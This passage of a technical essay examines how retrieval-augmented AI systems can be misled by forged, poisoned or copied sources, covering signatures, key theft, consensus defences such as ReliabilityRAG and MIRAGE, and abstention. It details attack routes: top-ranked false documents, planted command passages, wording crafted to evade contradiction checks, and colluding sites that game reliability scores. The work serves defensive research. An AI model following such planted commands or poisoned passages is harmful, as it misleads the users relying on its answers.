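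Few measured results exist for signatures in RAG. It would be useful to measure the share of retrieved passages that are signed, and the share of signed passages that nobody tampered with that still match their signatures after text extraction. If 5% of passages were signed and 90% of those still matched, the system could verify only 4.5% of what it retrieved. A detection rate for altered text would be less useful, since a hash catches practically any change.

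Adoption has started mainly with broadcasters, news agencies and governments. IPTC's list of publishers includes Westdeutscher Rundfunk, Deutsche Welle, Agence France-Presse (AFP), France Télévisions, NTB and RTÉ. The list does not show how much of its content each publisher signs, or whether it signs text at all. AFP tested C2PA on photos during the 2024 US election. It plans to complete a trial version for video in early 2027, according to TV Technology's *AFP, Dalet To Collaborate On News Video Provenance, Authenticity*. On 6 October 2026, the British government used Government Communications' *Content Credentials* to announce a trial on some of its own content.

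*Beyond Training* (2026) compared four commercial AI vendors, including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Google, and found that none provided cryptographic provenance for the collections their models search. The vendors' tools can return source addresses, but the model generates the citations, and nothing reveals whether they have been tampered with.

The EU's AI Act may do little to change this. It requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, which could make software for reading manifests more common, but it doesn't require newspapers to sign their own reporting.

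### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact text. The certificate adds that an authority linked the key to a name. The Nobel example shows how much this leaves open:

| Event | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes "Röntgen" to "Einstein" in a signed passage | Fails |
| A forger signs the Einstein story in the name of an institute he invented | Passes, if he has obtained a certificate for it |
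| A contributor adds the Einstein story to an encyclopedia that signs every page automatically | Passes |
| A thief signs the story with the magazine's key | Passes until the operator learns of the theft |
| Someone copies the biography, deletes the signature and changes the winner's name | No signature to check |

The person who signs a text may not have written it. In an example from *Witnessd* (2026), Alice could generate a text with a language model and sign it as her own. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a record of how a text was produced can also be false or incomplete, even if it has a valid signature.

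*Beyond the Document* (2026) notes that a signature authenticates the signed statement, not the facts behind it. A signature also does not show that the publisher is competent. A journal's signature on a flawed paper stays valid after the journal retracts the paper, because the text has not changed. The operator therefore still needs ratings and retraction data.

A certificate may also be weak evidence that a publisher has the right to use a famous name. Some authorities check only that the applicant controls a web address, so a forger who registers "nobel-physics-archive.org" can get a certificate for it without lying. He can also imitate a known name by replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same. Software should compare the exact identifier in the certificate with the operator's list rather than ask a model whether the name looks familiar. A name taken from a defunct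 newspaper, such as "The Houston Post", is harder to judge, and the operator has to decide who may use it.

Signatures help when a web address changes owners. The new owner can get a certificate for the address but normally won't have the old publisher's private key. A new key can therefore trigger the ownership check described earlier, though honest publishers also replace their keys.

Verifying every source doesn't show that the answer came from the cited ones. *ProvenAI* (2026) argues that uncited passages can influence an answer even when every document and citation is authentic. For example, a system could cite the signed Röntgen biography even though the model took its answer from the Einstein story. To find such cases, an auditor would have to remove passages one at a time and check whether the answer changes.

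### Stolen keys and revocation

If a thief copies the magazine's private key, his signature on the Einstein story is as valid as the magazine's own. Once the magazine notices, it asks the certificate authority to revoke the certificate. The system then has to reject the thief's article without rejecting the magazine's archive.

Time-stamps let an authority revoke a stolen signing key without invalidating articles signed before the theft. Suppose a thief steals a magazine's key on 1 March and signs a forged story about Einstein on 5 March, and the magazine discovers the theft on 15 March. If the authority dates the revocation from 1 March, the forged story's signature becomes invalid, while a biography with a January time-stamp remains valid. Without independent time-stamps, the thief could date his story to January too. The magazine also has to know roughly when the theft happened, because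 a revocation date that is too early invalidates honest articles and one that is too late leaves forged articles valid.

Software can check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid. C2PA recommends that the signer get the authority's reply before signing and attach it to the manifest, so others don't have to check. But if someone steals a magazine's signing key, then until the magazine reports the theft, the thief can also attach a reply confirming that the certificate is valid. A crawler therefore has to check again later.

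An operator also needs a rule for when software can't reach the certificate authority to check whether a certificate has been revoked. C2PA classifies this result as informational, not as a failure, so software that rejects only failures would accept the certificate even if it had been revoked.

Revoking a certificate takes effect only once the operator updates the index. In this example, if the operator rechecks certificates every week and caches answers for a week, the system could serve the false answer until 29 March, two weeks after the magazine discovered the theft. Storing each certificate's serial number lets the operator find all the affected passages with one search. Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key, but a thief who takes over the publisher's login could obtain new ones.

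### Unsigned text

Anyone can copy a signed article without its signature, and the copy then looks like any other unsigned page. Whether that should count against it depends on how many honest publishers sign. If a share s of honest pages and a share f of forged pages have signatures, then learning that a page has none multiplies the odds of forgery by

(1 − f) / (1 − s)

The table assumes that 2% of pages are forged and that forgers never sign, which is the assumption most favourable to distrusting unsigned text:

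| Honest pages with a signature | Probability that an unsigned page is forged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 95% | 29% |

Even when 95% of honest pages have signatures, most unsigned pages are honest. When only 5% have them, a missing signature is almost no evidence of forgery, and a system that required signatures would reject 95% of honest pages. Forgers can also sign pages under their own names, which further weakens the signal.

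The rejected pages would come mostly from small publishers. Signing requires someone to protect the keys, renew the certificates and keep the software working. IPTC says certificates are open to any publisher, but in its certificate policy it calls the current requirements potentially restrictive, because it wants to limit the number of eligible organisations in the early phase. A local history society with an accurate page on Röntgen may have no reason to apply.

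Some honest people also have good reasons not to sign. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs C2PA-enabled software, and later wants to pass footage to reporters anonymously. Identity details in the signed files could expose her.

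A fairer system would treat a signature only as proof of identity and would not rate a page higher just for being signed. A page signed by a publisher on the operator's list would get that publisher's rating, but one signed by an unknown institute would be rated the same as an unsigned page from an unknown site. In the Nobel case, a forger who signs the Einstein story under an invented name would get no advantage over the four small websites that name Röntgen without signatures.

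The operator can still be strict with publishers that always sign their articles. If a magazine has signed every article for two years and an unsigned one appears under its name, the system should withhold the magazine's credibility rating from it until it has checked the article on the magazine's own website. The system should do the same when a signature is broken, although the cause may be harmless, such as a program that changed the quotation marks.

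## Checking sources against one another when labels may be false

Besides checking each document's label or signature, a system can compare what the documents claim, which limits the damage from one wrong label. In the Nobel example, if each of the five passages gets one vote, Röntgen wins four to one whatever label the Einstein story has. But a forger who publishes six copies of that story wins a simple count six to four, so the system also has to find out which passages are independent.

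### The largest group that agrees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a defence for chatbots that search the web. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately. Passages that lead to "I don't know" drop out.
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another, compares every pair of answers.
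3. The software finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If several groups are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked passages.
4. The model answers again from that group alone.

In the Nobel case, the Einstein answer contradicts the other four, so the Röntgen passages form the largest group. Forging a better rank for the Einstein story has no effect because rank only breaks ties.

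Shen and colleagues assume that an attacker replaces k' of the k retrieved documents with any text. If the NLI model makes no mistakes and k' is less than k/2, the group contains exactly the honest documents. If it makes a limited number of mistakes and k' is at most k/5, the chance that a forged document enters the group shrinks exponentially as k grows. Real lists are short, so they also ran simulations in which the NLI model wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between honest and forged documents. Forged documents almost never entered the group unless they made up more than about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty.

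The proof assumes that NLI errors on different pairs are independent, but a forger would try to make them correlated. If a forged passage is worded so that the NLI model misses its contradiction with one Röntgen passage, the model will probably miss the contradiction with the other three as well.

Also, only relevant documents count toward the guarantee. In the search results that Shen and colleagues used, on average 19% to 31% of the documents contained the right answer word for word, depending on the question set. A list of ten might have only two or three passages with the right answer, so two or three matching forgeries could equal or outnumber them. Rank breaks ties between the groups, so a forged rank can then determine the answer.

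### A false document at the top of the list

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues rely more on rank. The system draws 20 random pairs of documents, with each document 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one above it. The model answers from each pair, and the software looks for the largest group of pairs whose answers agree. In a list of 50, the system has about a 99% chance of reading the first document at least once and about a 2% chance of reading the last.

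Moving a false document from the bottom of this list to the top is therefore much like forging its label. The researchers tested documents containing false statements in both positions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, for every task except biographies. Another model scored those out of 100.

| Task | False document first: ordinary RAG | False document first: ReliabilityRAG | False document last: ordinary RAG | False document last: ReliabilityRAG |
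|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 45.0 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 76.0 |
| Natural Questions | 59.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | 42.4 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 74.6 |
| Biographies | 80.3 | 76.1 | 66.1 | 80.7 |

An attack at the top rank lowered ReliabilityRAG's score by 4 to 15 points. It still beat ordinary RAG on the three sets of short questions but did worse on biographies. With the study's two smaller models, it also did worse than ordinary RAG on biographies, by just under 4 points each. Without an attack, it had scored at least as well as ordinary RAG with all three models. On biographies, then, a system that uses a reliability signal was easier to mislead than one that ignores it. The experiments on CrAM did not test for this. The evidence is thin, since the study used only 50 biographies and the gaps are small. The honest documents also kept their order, so this is milder than a full inversion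 of the labels.

When the list has ten documents, ReliabilityRAG uses rank only to break ties. In this setting it beat ordinary RAG on biographies with all three models, even when the false document came first. The shorter list may have helped, but the result supports using a doubtful signal only to break ties.

The researchers also planted documents that contained commands instead of false statements. On the news questions with Mistral 7B, the planted document reached the final group for 61.4% of questions when it was ranked first and 0.8% when it was ranked last. A more careful forger could make the model answer "Röntgen or Einstein", which an NLI model rarely classifies as contradicting "Röntgen". Such wording raised the share for first-ranked documents to 72.4%, but accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose the correct half of the answer.

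Shen and colleagues argue that the top rank is hard to get because search engines have resisted manipulation for decades. But in their experiments, a separate reranking program set the order, because the search snippets were often cut short. Such programs rank results mostly by how closely they match the question, and a forger can easily write text that matches closely.

For this version, the guarantee depends on the forged documents' share of the total weight, not on their number. If the system draws pairs of documents and needs more than half of the pairs to be free of forgeries, the forged share η must satisfy (1 − η)² > 1/2, so it must stay below about 29%. A single document could exceed that share if the operator replaced ranks with steep reliability scores and someone forged the highest score.

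Contradiction checking may also explain less of the benefit than one would expect from the method's design. In a test with ten documents, the researchers reversed the NLI model's decisions at random half the time, so the decisions carried no information. With a planted command in the last position, Mistral 7B still answered 51% of the news questions correctly, compared with 60% without the reversals and 12% for ordinary RAG. Much of the gain must have come from other parts of the method, perhaps because the model answered from fewer passages.

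### Limiting what a label can add

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, compare single sentences instead of whole answers. Their system treats each retrieved sentence as a claim and uses an NLI model to link claims from different passages that support or contradict each other. It then gives each claim c a score:

s(c) = log(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × retrieval

Here n is the number of claims that support it, trust is the website's rating, from 0.20 for a forum to 0.90 for a reference work, and retrieval is the search score, from 0 to 1. The software then removes claims one at a time as long as each removal increases the sum of all scores plus the strength of the supporting links minus the strength of the contradicting ones.

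Forging a website's rating can add at most 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.35 to a claim's score, while the claim's first supporter adds log 2, or 0.69. In the Nobel case, each Röntgen claim has three supporters, so one from an ordinary commercial site with a rating of 0.50 scores 1.39 + 0.25 = 1.64 before the retrieval score is added. The Einstein claim has no supporters, so the forged rating raises its score only from 0.10 to 0.45, and it is then removed because it contradicts four other claims.

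The cap gets weaker as support grows, because each further supporter adds less. A third supporter adds 0.29, less than the 0.35 a forger can gain, so a claim with two supporters and the best rating (1.55) outranks one with three supporters and the worst rating (1.49). Replacing 0.5 with 0.3 would reduce the forger's gain to 0.21 and put the claim with three supporters first in this case.

The ratings are easy to obtain because the software assigns them by looking for certain text in the web address. An address that contains "wiki" counts as a reference work, so a forger could probably get the top rating by registering a name such as "nobel-wiki.com".

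Eletter and colleagues tested five models on long answers, after GPT-4o-mini had rewritten some of the retrieved passages to contain errors. For GPT-5-mini, the newest of the five, the average factuality scores were:

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| Half false | 54.4 | 80.5 |
| All false | 37.7 | 73.7 |

When every passage was false, MIRAGE did well by discarding the passages and telling the model to answer from memory. It does this if the remaining claims come from fewer than two websites, or if more than 98% of the links between those claims are contradictions. The instruction to answer from memory also asks the model to be open about uncertainty. The researchers say this may account for part of MIRAGE's lead over the model without retrieval, which scored 70.3.

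This check blocked every set of entirely false passages, which is surprising for such a lenient rule. With GPT-4o-mini, removing the requirement for two websites lowered the score on these sets by 26.5%, while removing the limit on contradictions lowered it by only 4.9%. One possible explanation is that the rewritten passages had lost their web addresses, which a forger's pages would have, so the software counted them all as one unknown site. The rewriting program also changed each passage separately, so the errors rarely matched. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation repeated across sources may appear trustworthy.

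MIRAGE runs a new search for evidence against up to eight of the leading claims, which could help against a coordinated forger. If the first search returned only copies of the Einstein story, the new one might find a page that names Röntgen. When half the passages were false, removing this step lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 83.4 to 71.0.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines NLI checks with several signs of poisoning in a single trust score. The system detected every planted instruction, but had more trouble with small edits to existing text, such as replacing "Röntgen" with "Einstein" in a genuine biography. The paper proposes checking such swapped names against Wikidata, a public database of facts. It measured how often the system detected poisoning, but not how often the final answers were wrong.

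### Reliability learned from agreement

A system can also estimate each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. In Hwang and colleagues' voting design, every source starts with the same weight. The system treats the winning answer to each of a set of test questions as correct and sets each source's reliability to the share of its answers that won. It then repeats the vote with these reliabilities as the weights until they settle.

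A group of colluding sources can manufacture these ratings, even though no one can forge them by editing a table. Suppose three of five sites belong to one forger. They answer 80% of the test questions truthfully and give the same false answer to the other 20%, while the two honest sites are always right. The forger's sites win every vote, so the system rates them 100% reliable and the honest ones 80%. With the weights that Hwang and colleagues use, N·p − 1, each of the forger's sites gets a weight of 4 and each honest site gets 3. Repeating the procedure doesn't change the ratings, because the forger's sites now win the disputed questions by 12 to 6.

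The published tests do not cover collusion among sources. In these tests, a lying source chose one of nine wrong answers at random, so any two lying sources agreed only about one time in nine. This helps explain why the method still worked when seven of nine sources were unreliable.

Reliability estimates can also be wrong when sources don't collude. When a source had no relevant document, the model sometimes answered from memory, and the source got credit for the answer. One test used one good source and four bad sources that covered few of the questions. These credits gave the bad sources too much weight, and accuracy was 49.0%. Filtering out answers that the documents did not support raised accuracy to 53.7%, close to the 54.1% reached with the true reliabilities.

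A forger can also earn a high rating by giving mostly correct answers. A site that answers 199 of 200 test questions correctly and lies on the one that matters keeps a rating of 99.5%. Hwang and colleagues mention a related case, in which a reliable source is hacked and suddenly publishes falsehoods but keeps its old weight until the next update. Capping each source's weight limits the damage in both cases.

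### Six copies of one story

Caps on single passages don't stop a forger who publishes more passages. ReliabilityRAG's guarantee limits the number of forged documents, and copying is the cheapest way to exceed that limit. MIRAGE counts support between any two passages, even on the same website, so six copies of the Einstein story would each have five supporters and the four Röntgen passages three each. Its requirement for two websites is hardly an obstacle when the Pravda network has 150 domains. A system therefore has to group passages that share an origin and give each group one vote:

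| Passages | One vote per passage | One vote per origin |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent for Röntgen, one for Einstein | Röntgen, 4 to 1 | Röntgen, 4 to 1 |
| Four independent for Röntgen, six copies for Einstein | Einstein, 6 to 4 | Röntgen, 4 to 1 |
| Four reprints of one article for Röntgen, six copies for Einstein | Einstein, 6 to 4 | Tie, 1 to 1 |
| Four independent for Röntgen, six rewritten versions that pass as separate | Einstein, 6 to 4 | Einstein, 6 to 4 |

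The grouping has to happen before the model reads the passages, since repetition can sway a model even when nobody counts votes.

The usual way to find copies is to cut each text into overlapping runs of words and compare the runs. A text of 100 words contains 96 runs of five words. If a copyist changes one word in the middle, five runs change and 91 stay the same. The similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs across both texts, or 91 / (96 + 96 − 91) = 0.90. If the copyist changes ten words spread through the text, the similarity falls to 46 / 146 = 0.32. Changing every fifth word reduces the similarity to zero, although 80 of the 100 words are the same.

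A language model can do this rewriting in seconds. Comparing embeddings would still catch many paraphrases, but it would also group honest articles that report the same fact independently. If the software merged the four Röntgen passages for that reason, their four votes would count as one.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared wording. Suppose two sources are each wrong 10% of the time, and there are nine equally likely wrong answers. If they work independently, the probability that they give the same wrong answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/9, or about 0.1%. If one always copies the other, it is 10%, which is 90 times higher. Both give the right answer 81% of the time if they are independent and 90% if one copies, so agreement on a right answer is almost no evidence of copying. To use this test, an operator needs the sources' past answers to questions that are now settled, and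 a new site has none.

Other clues to copying don't depend on the text. Several sites may have the same owner, publish a story within minutes of one another, or cite the same otherwise unknown archive. An operator can also trace the citations, and if all six pages cite one blog post, they count as one source however differently they are written. None of these clues proves copying, and honest newspapers that print the same agency report would show several of them. Counting those newspapers as one source is still correct, because the agency is their only source for the story.

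### When the minority is right

Comparing sources can also suppress a correct answer. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two sources said November 2018, one said November 2017, and three had no answer. The correct answer was 2017, but a plain vote chose 2018. A vote weighted by estimated reliability chose 2017, because the estimate was 0.89 for the correct source and only 0.26 and 0.32 for the two that said 2018. With six sources, these estimates give 2017 a weight of 4.34 and 2018 a weight of 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48.

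A strict cap would have blocked this. If each weaker source counted as one vote and no source counted as more than two, the result would have been a tie. But no cap can stop every forged expert and let every real one through, because the software can't distinguish them. Both appear as one highly rated source against several low-rated ones. The choice of cap depends on how often each occurs, so a collection that only staff can edit can allow larger differences in weight than one built from the open web.

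More sources do not help if most of them share a misconception. Suppose there are two possible answers and each independent source is right 60% of the time. A majority of five is then right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. If each source is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 15%.

Corrections are the most predictable case in which the minority of sources is right. When a journal retracts a paper, dozens of articles may still repeat its finding, and they would outvote the single retraction notice. A system should apply retraction data before it counts sources, and it should also consider dates. If a question is about the present, five old pages that name a company's former director should not outvote one recent page that names the new one.

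### When to decline to answer

Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer does enough harm. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L and no answer counts as 0, the system should answer only when its probability p of being right satisfies

p > L / (1 + L)

For trivia, where L might be 1, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 80%. In the earlier weighted vote, one forged "high" label against four honest "low" ones gave Einstein a 64% probability, so the system would give the false answer at the 50% threshold and abstain at the 80% threshold. But p is calculated from the labels, so a forger can raise it. If the operator assumed that "high" sources are right 99% of the time, the same vote would give Einstein 95%, which passes both thresholds. Abstention therefore works only if the weights are also capped.

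A simpler test is to remove each source in turn and see whether the answer changes. If one forged label is enough to make the system answer Einstein, removing that passage changes the answer to Röntgen, which shows that the answer depends on a single source. With one vote per passage and four independent passages for Röntgen, no single removal changes the result, and the system can answer. The test would also flag the correct minority in the *Shameless* example. It should remove whole groups of copies rather than single passages, since removing one of six copies leaves the other five.

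Most of the published systems answer instead of abstaining. When no group has a clear majority, ReliabilityRAG still follows the highest-ranked documents, though Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could present several views or ask the user to clarify the question. MIRAGE falls back on the model's memory, which is reasonable for a question about the first Nobel Prize but not for one about last week's news. This caution has a drawback even without an attack, because MIRAGE also fell back on memory for 12.8% of the questions whose passages were all clean.

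A forger may also be satisfied if the system gives no answer. For example, someone who wants to hide a product recall could publish a few pages that contradict it, and that could be enough to make a cautious system decline. For disputed questions, the system can instead give both answers with the number of independent sources for each. In the Nobel case, the user would read that four separate sources name Röntgen and that six pages with nearly identical text name Einstein.
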